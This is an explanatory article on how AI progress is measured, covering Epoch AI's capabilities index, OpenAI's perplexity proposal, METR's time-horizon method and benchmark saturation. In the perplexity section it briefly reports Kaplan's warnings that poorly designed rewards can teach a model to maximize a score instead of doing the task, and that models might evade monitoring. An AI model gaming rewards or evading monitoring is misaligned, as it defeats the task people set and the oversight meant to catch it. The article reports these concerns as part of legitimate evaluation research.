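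In an analysis of data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI fitted one straight line to the 13 reasoning models that set a record on release and another to the 10 non-reasoning models that did so. The line for reasoning models has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. The line for non-reasoning models rose by 6 points a year between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Epoch AI counted every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model. In an earlier analysis, it divided the record scores by date instead and got about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 after. So the faster rate barely depends on how Epoch AI divides the data, but the slower rate depends on it somewhat.

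| Frontier model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 raised the frontier to 174, according to a dashboard by Globaia that uses Epoch AI's data. The trend line for reasoning models, fitted to releases up to June, predicted 168 for that month. The new record is at the upper end of the prediction's 90 per cent interval, which was about 174.

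Small leads on this scale mean little because the interval around each score is about six points wide. Claude Fable 5, for example, beat GPT-5.5 Pro's record by only 0.8 points. Earlier scores are even less certain, and Epoch AI advises caution with any estimate from before 2023. It has extended the index back to December 2021, more than two years after GPT-2's release. The method could extend the index to GPT-2 only if enough models had scores on both the old tests and the newer ones.

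### One ability or several?

The formula gives each model a single number, which can't fully describe its abilities, since one model may be better at writing code and another at working with pictures. Ho and colleagues checked how much this limitation matters by comparing predicted scores with actual ones. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the single number accounted for 81 per cent of the variation in scores on average, and on those with more than 25 it accounted for 71 per cent.

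The prediction errors follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test that involves images. The errors for Google's Gemini models tended to go in the opposite directions. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, whose analysis Ho and colleagues cite, looked for the dimensions that best summarise the same data. The first was close to general ability, and he called the second "Claudiness", which means being good at code but poor at vision and mathematics. Together they explained most of the variation.

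One number therefore seems good enough to describe general progress, but less good for predicting a particular skill. Someone who wants to forecast month-long software projects should probably give more weight to coding tests than the ECI does. The choice of tests also affects the trend. The collection leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would make it count about twice as much without adding any questions. Proper item response theory avoids this problem by using the result on each question, but developers often publish only the average. Epoch AI found one index, based on a programming test called WeirdML V2, that showed no faster progress after reasoning models arrived. Models get only five attempts on that test and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not trained for much. The result is suggestive at most, because the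 test has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

### Thin links and few sources

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) began as a forecast of AI milestones but became an audit of the evidence, covering 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026. Only seven of them have both a public estimate of training compute and a time horizon measured by METR. Developers had kept the compute secret for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including every one from 2026, and METR had measured none of the 35 open-weight systems. A plot of time horizon against compute would therefore have seven points, from a few developers over a short period.

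Ho and colleagues had a similar shortage of data when they used their scale to estimate how fast better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability. They had enough data on only three families of models, all versions of Meta's Llama. Their central estimate was a sixfold reduction a year, but estimates across the three families ranged from no reduction to fiftyfold.

Links between successive versions of a test also rest on few systems. Seven systems in the audit had time horizons on both the old and the new version of METR's test. When the horizon doubled on the old version, it grew about 2.3-fold on the new one. A chart that used the old version for early models and the new version for later ones would therefore get the growth rate wrong. Costa had six systems with scores on both MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The gap between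 two systems was about as wide on one test as on the other when measured on the logistic scale that the ECI uses, but about 1.3 times as wide on MMLU-Pro in plain percentages. With six or seven systems, researchers can detect only a large mismatch, of around 25 per cent. They would need between 23 and 31 systems to detect one of 10 per cent.

The ECI is more reliable than this because it estimates a separate slope for each test, needs no figures for compute and has many more models in common between tests. The audit's other main finding is that METR supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results, or 73 per cent. Costa rightly points out that 52 results from one set of tasks are not 52 independent confirmations. But Costa had chosen the systems for a study of compute and time horizons, so METR was bound to supply a large share of the results.

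*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) gives the sources of 4,605 benchmark scores in Epoch AI's database. Epoch AI measured 23 per cent of them itself, 34 per cent came from other organisations' leaderboards, and 26 per cent were reported by the models' developers. The remaining 17 per cent had no stated source. Developers reported a larger share, 40 per cent, on the ten older benchmarks that connect models from before and after mid-2024. A scale covering both periods therefore relies most on companies' reports about their own products where it connects the two, which is also where an error does the most damage.

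Zhu needed a scale of ability to measure how fast AI is getting cheaper after adjusting for quality, and used nearly the same formula as Ho and colleagues. Six of the nine connecting benchmarks that Zhu could test behaved differently for older and newer models. The difference was consistent with contamination, which means that a model's training data included test questions or answers. Leaving out those six benchmarks hardly changed the ranking of the models, with a correlation of 0.998 between the two rankings.

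The distances between the models changed a great deal. Under two of Zhu's three ways of handling measurement error, the part of the price fall that comes from rising ability shrank to about half. Under the third, the change was smaller and could have been zero. In the example with three models, a wrong slope also left the order intact but moved the new model from 4 to 3. Zhu's result concerns prices and doesn't prove that the ECI's figure of 14 points a year is wrong. But a rate in points per year depends on the distances between models, so agreement on which model is best does little to support it. The comparison between 14 and 6 is probably more reliable than either figure, though contamination that affected newer models more would inflate it too.

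### Perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that needs no test questions. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* describes how the company has for years tracked its models by how well they predict text they have not seen. For each token, the model gives a probability p to the one that comes next. The average of −ln p over the whole text is the log-perplexity, also called the loss, and lower is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of about 0.69.

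On OpenAI's internal code, GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If those are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct token a probability of 37 per cent and GPT-4 gave it 40 per cent. A model that scored about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further big changes between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be. He suggested that AI companies agree on limits, based partly on this measure, and not cross them until they can better understand and monitor their models.

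Perplexity has some advantages over an index of benchmarks. It doesn't depend on anyone writing harder questions every year, and it registers improvements too small to show up in a test score. But it can only fall so far, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Pachocki concedes that the lowest possible value is unknown and that perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about. People could connect a log-perplexity of 0.76 with being good at research mathematics only after a model had reached it.

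Companies' scores are hard to compare because each company uses its own text and its own way of dividing it into tokens. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 80, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 80, their average losses per token will be 0.80 and 1.00. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's head of AI made the same general objection. OpenAI's curve may also have this problem, since the company changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters, rather than the number of tokens, would correct for the difference in tokens.

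A deeper problem is that perplexity measures a model after pretraining, the first stage, when it learns to predict text. Reasoning models get most of their skill from the next stage, reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful answers. In the post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released nearly three years apart, are almost level on OpenAI's curve. They are 27 points apart on the ECI.

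Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. He called loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives his comparison of loss with scores on Anthropic's in-house version of the ECI. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all had a loss between 0.902 and 0.904, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

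Kaplan's argument uses an index with all the weaknesses described above, but it depends only on how the index ranks the models, which is the reliable part. His four scores are also within two points of the public ECI scores, though the two versions of the index are not independent.

Kaplan also warned that companies could manipulate the measure once a limit depended on it. A company near the limit might, for example, choose text that its model predicts badly. A limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to maximize a score instead of doing the task. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds, from the same exchange, that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods. Kaplan would combine several measures, including benchmark indices taken after all training is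 complete and direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring.

Perplexity remains informative about models of the same kind from one company. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 both came before OpenAI built reasoning into its main models. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, the loss fell by 0.028 and the score on Anthropic's index rose by 10 points. From GPT-4o to o3, a reasoning model, the score rose by 22 points with almost no change in loss.

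## How is AI ability measured in human working time?

METR's time horizon measures AI ability in the working time of a skilled person. This unit is more familiar than the ECI's, and nobody can work out from an ECI score of 174 which jobs a model can do. The two measures use similar statistics, but METR measures a task's difficulty by timing people on it, whereas Epoch AI infers a test's difficulty from the models' own scores.

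### From tasks to a trend line

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind the seven-month doubling time. The researchers chose 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking out the file most likely to contain a password. Another 97 take between one minute and about 30 hours, and seven are eight-hour research problems in machine learning. One nine-minute task is to find and fix a fault in the input files for a molecular simulation, and one eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster. Where automatic marking gives a graded score, the researchers set the pass mark at the level people reach, so a score just below it counts as a failure.

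To find out how long the tasks take people, METR recruited professionals with an average of about five years' experience and paid them bonuses for success and speed. METR's own staff did the shortest tasks. Together they made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person took an hour and another took four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4), or two hours. METR estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no usable human time.

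Thirteen models then tried each task about eight times. A program called a scaffold passed a model's commands to a computer and returned the output, so that the models had the same tools as the people. For each model, the researchers fitted a curve to the results:

p = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, β is the slope, and σ is the logistic function from the ECI formula. The fitting program looks for the values of h and β that best match the model's successes and failures. As with the ECI, the chance is one half when the two quantities in the bracket are equal, so h is the 50 per cent horizon. The formula uses the logarithm of time because it predicts success well, accounting for 83 per cent of the variation between tasks in the models' average success rate.

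The last step is to plot each model's horizon against its release date, on a scale where every doubling takes up the same height. A straight line on that chart means a constant doubling time.

Suppose a model has a 50 per cent horizon of one hour and a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length. A four-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the model's chance of success is σ(−1.2), or about 23 per cent.

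| Task length | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 77% |
| 30 minutes | 65% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 2 hours | 35% |
| 4 hours | 23% |
| 8 hours | 14% |

To find the 80 per cent horizon, we solve σ(x) = 0.8, which gives x = ln 4, or about 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives about 2.3 doublings, so the task must be about five times shorter than the 50 per cent horizon, or 12 minutes. This ratio is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues also found that 80 per cent horizons were roughly five times shorter.

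### The measured horizons

In March 2025 the best model in the study was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of 59 minutes. GPT-3 had failed every task longer than a minute. Horizons doubled about every seven months (212 days, with a 95 per cent interval of 171 to 249), or grew a little over threefold a year. Models from 2024 alone gave a doubling time of about three months, but there were too few of them for a reliable forecast.

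Kwa and colleagues also had people read the records of failed attempts. In 12 of 31 failures, a version of GPT-4 had kept repeating an action that didn't work. The later reasoning model o1 did this in only 2 of 32. Part of the growth therefore came from recovering after mistakes, which LeCun's error formula assumes a model never does.

METR released an enlarged task collection, Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026. It added 73 tasks and removed 15, for a total of 228, and increased the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31.

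| Model | Horizon on original tasks (minutes) | Horizon on version 1.1 (minutes) | 95% interval on version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | 1.6–7.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 170–729 |

Older models did worse on the new tasks and newer models did better, which made the trend steeper and shortened the doubling time for models since 2023 to 131 days. For models since 2024, the doubling time fell from 109 days to 89. For all models since 2019, it stayed at 196 days, though METR had to reuse the original estimates for models before GPT-4. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. Growth has been faster since 2024 on both sets of tasks, but how much faster depends on which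 set is used.

By March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached a 50 per cent horizon of about 12 hours. That figure included a correction METR made after finding that its fitting program wrongly penalised steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty cut the 50 per cent horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because its collection had too few hard tasks.

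The November 2026 update added much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers. Their doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days) is equivalent to a tenfold increase a year. It lies between the two recent figures from version 1.1, so it isn't by itself evidence of a further acceleration.

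### What the number means

A horizon of 27 hours refers to tasks that would take a person 27 hours. The hours measure how difficult a task is, not how long a model can work unattended, as METR explains on its page of current measurements. Models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A model might finish a ten-hour task in one hour, or spend ten hours on a one-hour task and still fail.

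METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task, because a thousand people could each solve one. A typical long task is debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes another fault and the next step depends on what the programmer has already tried.

The person in the comparison is also a newcomer to the project, such as a new employee or a freelance contractor. When METR tried the method on its own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the software's maintainers did, so a horizon measured against the maintainers would be much shorter. Each horizon applies only to the kind of work on which it was measured. In a later comparison, METR found that horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but those for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter.

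The 50 per cent is also easy to misread. It could mean that a model can do half of all two-hour tasks every time, or that it has an even chance on each. In METR's example, GPT-5 fell between the two. Its horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

This limits what a user can gain by trying again. If every attempt had an independent 50 per cent chance of success, three attempts would produce at least one success on 87.5 per cent of tasks. But a model that always fails on a third of tasks can't get past 67 per cent, however many attempts it makes. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found a similar pattern across 26 models. When a model attempted the same task repeatedly, its attempts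 all succeeded or all failed in 83 per cent of cases, compared with the roughly 60 per cent expected if attempts had been independent.

### How far off the horizons could be

In January 2026 Thomas Kwa, the original paper's lead author, published a list for METR of the method's limitations. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 had been 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. It therefore makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10 or 20 per cent ahead of the last one.

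The slope of the trend is more certain than any one model's horizon, because many of the measurement errors affect all the models in the same way. If the collection contains unusually easy tasks, for example, every model's horizon comes out too long, which raises the whole line without making it steeper.

A second METR analysis, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), tested how much recent time horizons would change under other reasonable modelling choices.

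| Change to the analysis | Effect on 50% horizon | Effect on 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Use another curve | down by up to 35% | up by up to 100% |
| Correct for errors in task lengths | down by about 30% (range 0 to 60%) | up by about 20% (range 0 to 50%) |
| Leave out published tasks | small for most models, down 40% for Claude Opus 4.6 | down for most recent models |

The choice of curve matters because models sometimes fail tasks that should be trivial. When METR counted all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes, the model's 50 per cent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80 per cent horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there make the fitted curve less steep, and it reaches 50 per cent at a longer task length.

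The effect of the public tasks came mostly from a few machine-learning research problems, on which Claude Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects the model is simply good at problems of that type. Even so, a few tasks were enough to move the horizon from 12 hours to about 7.

Errors in task lengths are harder to correct. METR estimates that 80 per cent of individual human times are within about a factor of three of the true length, and 80 per cent of researchers' guesses are within a factor of four. The longest listed times are the most likely to be overestimates, since some are that long only because someone worked slowly or guessed too high. Only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in version 1.1 have measured human times.

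*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), calculates how these uncertainties affect the horizons and the doubling times. METR's calculation treats each task's length as exactly known. Allowing for uncertainty in the lengths widened the confidence intervals on the horizons by 14 per cent. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis.

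If one model has a horizon of 1 hour and a later one has a horizon of 8 hours, the later one is three doublings ahead. If every human time should have been 2.3 times as long, the horizons become 2.3 and 18.4 hours, which are still three doublings apart. The error also has little effect on forecasts. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so at the November rate it moves the date of a month-long horizon by a little over four months. The error matters much more to a company deciding which tasks to give a model today.

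An error that grows with task length would change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have introduced such an error by giving the harder tasks to stronger people, but lacked the data to test this. Suppose the 8-hour tasks in the example would have taken ordinary professionals 16 hours, while the 1-hour tasks were timed correctly. The models would then be four doublings apart instead of three. If they were released 21 months apart, the doubling time would be just over five months instead of seven.

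Kwa replies to such worries that METR's longest tasks are roughly 10,000 times as long as its shortest, so even an error that grows with task length wouldn't change the long-run doubling time much. He also reports a caution from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that errors in the long tasks could still distort the apparent acceleration during 2025. That seems right, because a one-year trend covers only a few doublings and depends heavily on the tasks with the least reliable times.

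The two men would probably disagree most with ErnestScribbler's alternatives over how to treat failed attempts. METR ignores them, but an attempt that fails after six hours could be evidence that the task takes longer than six. Counting failures this way raised the time horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. Kwa defends leaving them out on the grounds that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task.

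### Whether each doubling is the same size

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption by replacing log₂ t with a curve that can rise faster in some places than in others but can never fall. One of their two versions also gives each task a difficulty of its own. They divided METR's 79 families of similar tasks into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. Both versions were more accurate than METR's type of curve on all 12 measures.

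They found that difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. A small gain in ability therefore lengthens the horizon a great deal in that range, and going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The most affected models are six from around the time of GPT-4, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some of their new horizons fall outside METR's 95 per cent intervals.

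Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. METR calculates horizons without using release dates, so the method doesn't automatically produce the straight line on its chart. Their work also supports the chart. They rescaled their own estimates of each model's ability to match it, without converting them to minutes, and the points fell almost exactly on METR's, with a correlation of about 0.998.

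METR's curve uses tasks of every length, so one flat stretch barely affects the estimate of a model's ability. The error comes from converting that ability to minutes. Equal distances on METR's chart therefore seem to be roughly equal steps in ability, but the times beside them are wrong for models in the flat region.

This matters for month-long software projects because nobody knows how the conversion behaves beyond about 30 hours. If difficulty rises slowly between a week and a month, models that can complete week-long projects will soon complete month-long ones. If it rises steeply, they may take much longer than the past doubling time implies. The shape of the trend is uncertain too. In *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Moss fitted four reasonable statistical models that match the past about equally well but give very different forecasts.

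### The 50 per cent threshold

When METR published its result for Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, many people on social media reacted with alarm. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus replied that a 50 per cent success rate is an arbitrary and low bar. He argued that the main problem with such models is reliability, which a chart based on that bar doesn't address. He also noted that METR's 80 per cent chart has the same general shape but much lower values, and that there are no figures for 95 or 99 per cent.

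Using 50 per cent makes statistical sense because the curve is steepest there, so the data fix that point most precisely. In the example with a slope of 0.6, an error of one percentage point in the success rate moves the 50 per cent horizon by about 5 per cent. Near the top the curve is almost flat, so the 98 per cent horizon is more than twice as long as the 99 per cent one. But a precise 50 per cent horizon doesn't help someone who needs a model to be right nearly every time, and Kwa agrees that some work is worth automating only at success rates above 98 per cent.

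If a higher success threshold lowered the trend without slowing it, Marcus's objection would mean only that models reach each task length later. In the March 2025 paper, the 80 per cent horizon doubled every 213 days and the 50 per cent horizon every 212. A fivefold gap between the two horizons is 2.3 doublings, so a model would reach any given length at 80 per cent about 16 months after one first reached it at 50 per cent. At the November 2026 rate, the delay would be about eight months.

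Later models fit this pattern less closely. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports an 80 per cent horizon of 27 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, less than a tenth of its 50 per cent horizon. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, the 50 per cent horizon grew almost fivefold, while the 80 per cent horizon grew less than twofold, from 15 minutes to 27.

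Some of that gap may come from METR's curve, which has only two adjustable numbers. Success on harder tasks can make the fitted slope gentler and so lower the 80 per cent horizon, even if the model is no less reliable on short tasks. The largest correction METR found for recent models was a doubling, which would raise Claude Opus 4.5's 80 per cent horizon to 54 minutes. Even then, the 80 per cent horizon would have grown more slowly than the 50 per cent one. Marcus's objection therefore has some force against the rate of improvement as well as the level, at least for that period.

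How much this matters depends on whether anyone can check the result easily, as with LeCun's compounding errors. If an expert has to spend hours looking for a hidden mistake, a 50 per cent horizon is a poor guide to which tasks are worth giving to an AI.

Marcus is also right that nobody has measured a 99 per cent horizon. Kwa estimates that measuring one would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths, more than version 1.1 has in total. The tasks would also have to be almost free of faults. If 2 per cent of them were impossible because of errors in the instructions or the marking, even a perfect model would score 98 per cent, and its 99 per cent horizon would be measured as zero.

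## How does benchmark saturation distort trends?

A benchmark is saturated when the leading systems score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. Saturation makes rankings uncertain and distorts trends. Steady progress can look like a slowdown on one test and then a sudden acceleration on the test that replaces it.

### Why steady progress seems to slow down

Suppose a company releases a model every six months, and each has one more unit of ability than the last on a logistic scale like the ECI's. If the test has a slope of 1 and the first model scores 50 per cent, the next four score 73, 88, 95 and 98. The gains shrink from 23 points to 15, 7 and 3, although the models are improving at a constant rate.

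Mistakes in the answer key exaggerate this effect. In the third column of the table, 6 per cent of the key's answers are wrong, and every model loses the point on those questions. The last column shows the ability someone would infer from these scores if they ignored the mistakes.

| True ability | Score with a correct key | Score with 6% wrong answers | Inferred ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 47% | −0.1 |
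| 1 | 73% | 69% | 0.8 |
| 2 | 88% | 83% | 1.6 |
| 3 | 95% | 90% | 2.1 |
| 4 | 98% | 92% | 2.5 |

Errors in the answer key lower the highest achievable score to 94 per cent. If percentages are converted to a logistic scale with an assumed ceiling of 100 per cent, the steps in inferred ability shrink from 0.9 to 0.3. The conversion removes the false slowdown only if it uses the right ceiling.

About 6.5 per cent of MMLU's questions contain errors, according to Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, so no model can score much above 93 per cent without cheating. GPT-4 scored 86.4 per cent in 2023, GPT-4o 88.7 in 2024 and GPT-4.1 90.2 in 2025. The gain fell from 2.3 points to 1.5, a marked slowdown in raw scores. On a logistic scale with a ceiling of 100 per cent, the two gains are 0.21 and 0.16 units. With a ceiling of 93.5 per cent, they are 0.42 and 0.39, so progress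 barely slowed on this measure.

A test is also only a sample of the questions its designers could have asked. On a 200-question test with a correct key, the 95 per cent margin of error on the gap between the last two models in the example is about 3.5 points. The real gap is just under 3, so the test can't reliably show that the last model is better. It would need about 280 questions for the gap to equal the margin of error, or about 830 if 6 per cent of the key is wrong. For the step from 50 to 73 per cent, about 32 questions are enough. (These figures treat the two scores as independent. Comparing the models question by question would reduce the noise somewhat.)

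### Why the next test seems to show a leap

Researchers usually replace a saturated test with one that current models fail. Suppose a new test with a difficulty of 6 appears with the fifth model in the example. That model scores 98 per cent on the old test and 12 per cent on the new one, and its successors score 27, 50 and 73 per cent on the new test. Someone who always quotes the hardest test in use would report gains of 23, 15, 7 and 3 points, then 15, 23 and 23, even though the models improved at the same rate throughout.

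The choice of test can affect a comparison of two models just as much. In April 2026 Anthropic compared Claude Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, which it had released two months earlier. The table adds the gain on a logistic scale with an assumed slope of 1 and ceiling of 100 per cent.

| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview | Gain in points | Gain on a logistic scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
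| SWE-bench Multimodal | 27.1% | 59.0% | 31.9 | 1.4 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 53.4% | 77.8% | 24.4 | 1.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 80.8% | 93.9% | 13.1 | 1.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 91.3% | 94.5% | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| MMMLU | 91.1% | 92.7% | 1.6 | 0.2 |

The three SWE-bench tests all involve repairing software. The new model's gain in percentage points is more than twice as large on the hardest test as on the easiest, but the three gains are similar on the logistic scale. GPQA Diamond consists of 198 science questions that experts can answer and most other people can't, and MMMLU consists of questions like MMLU's in 14 languages. The gains on these two tests are small on either scale. The highest achievable scores on them may be below 100 per cent, or the new model may really have improved less at answering such questions.

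Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, replaced MMLU as the usual test of knowledge. When it came out in early 2025, the best model scored 13.4 per cent, and by April 2026 the best score Lee found was 44.7 per cent. Over roughly the same period, companies stopped reporting MMLU results because scores had stopped rising.

Choosing questions that models fail can make scores rise even when the models haven't improved. Suppose designers write 1,000 questions, and a current model has an independent 30 per cent chance of answering each one correctly. The designers test the model once on each question and discard the 300 or so it gets right. The model has scored zero on the remaining 700, but would score about 30 per cent on a second try. The effect is smaller in practice because, as Nguyen and Fithian found, a model's attempts at the same question tend to have the same result.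 Even so, a new test's first reported scores are a poor starting point for a trend line.

### Revised and abandoned tests

Researchers often repair a benchmark after they publish it, and the repairs change the scores. Anthropic ran Claude Mythos Preview on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks at a computer's command line, and it scored 82 per cent. With the fixes from version 2.1 and a time limit about four times as long, the same model scored 92.1 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 65.4 per cent on version 2.0. Comparing that score with 92.1 gives a gain of 27 points, but the gain was 17 points with both models on version 2.0.

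Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* records a similar break in February 2026, when the group upgraded the software through which models take the test and raised their limits on text. Scores rose significantly, but Epoch AI retested only the most important models. Its standard chart now leaves out results from the older version.

Companies have also tested models on different numbers of problems from the same benchmark. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489, because some problems would not run properly on their computers. A model that solved 75 per cent of the 477 problems and none of the other 23 would score under 72 per cent on the full set.

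METR enlarged its task collection in January 2026, which made its trend steeper but also left gaps in the record, because researchers often can't run old models on a new test. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives new estimates for only 14 of the 33 models on the old list. Companies had withdrawn some of the others, and some would have needed different software.

Some series of benchmark scores end because a company drops the test. Anthropic's comparison, for example, has no SWE-bench Verified score for GPT-5.4 because OpenAI had stopped using that test. If companies drop tests when scores stop rising, the tests in any current announcement will tend to show rapid progress, whatever the real rate.

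### How to tell that a benchmark is saturated

Researchers can estimate a test's ceiling from its scores. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) fitted a logistic curve with an adjustable ceiling, another S-shaped curve and a straight line to the best scores to date on each of five tests. He kept whichever fitted best after a penalty for complexity. The ceilings were 94 per cent for MMLU, 92 for GPQA Diamond and 104 for HumanEval, a programming test. A straight line fitted best on two mathematics tests, so he had no ceiling estimate for those.

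The estimated ceiling for MMLU agrees well with the known error rate. The HumanEval estimate is impossible, though it suggests that scores had not begun to level off. The GPQA Diamond estimate was soon too low, as Krakauer's data end in December 2025 and two models had scored above 94 per cent by April 2026. Each curve rests on only 7 to 10 record scores, and for MMLU a straight line fitted almost as well as the logistic curve. A fitted ceiling is therefore weak evidence that progress is about to stop.

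Krakauer also measures how well a test separates models by taking the standard deviation of scores among models released at about the same time. As this spread approaches zero, the test stops being informative. The GPQA Diamond scores of the four leading models in Anthropic's comparison had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, which is smaller than the sampling error of about 1.8 points for a single score on 198 questions. On the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, a proof-writing contest, the same models' scores had a standard deviation of about 26 points.

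*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the highest that the test seems to allow. The second condition is needed because models also have similar scores when they all fail. If the top models are level but far from the ceiling, the paper calls the benchmark stagnated.

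Akhtar and colleagues studied 60 text-based benchmarks, most of them from developers' reports on their models. For each benchmark, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by its standard error to get a ratio R. Their saturation index is exp(−R²), which is 1 when the top five scores are level and falls towards 0 as they spread out. Twenty-nine benchmarks had an index of at least 0.7, which they count as high saturation, and 14 of those had an index of at least 0.9.

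The figure of nearly half depends a good deal on how Akhtar and colleagues calculated the standard error. To stop very large tests from dominating the results, they replaced the number of questions with its square root. Suppose the top five models score between 90 and 95 per cent on a 200-question test. The index is 0.77 (high) using the square root, about 14, but would be 0.03 (low) using the full 200. When they tested this change on their own data, the benchmarks stayed in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18 per cent stayed in the same one of five bands.

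The index also uses the best score so far as the ceiling, so it can be high even when the top five models all do badly on a benchmark. The study is better evidence about which benchmarks have lost the most power to separate models than about how many have reached their limit.

Age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43 per cent were saturated, compared with 55 per cent of those more than five years old. That trend was not statistically significant by itself, but age had a more consistent effect when the analysis included the other features. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated, partly because of how the saturation index is calculated, since more questions reduce the standard error and so lower the index.

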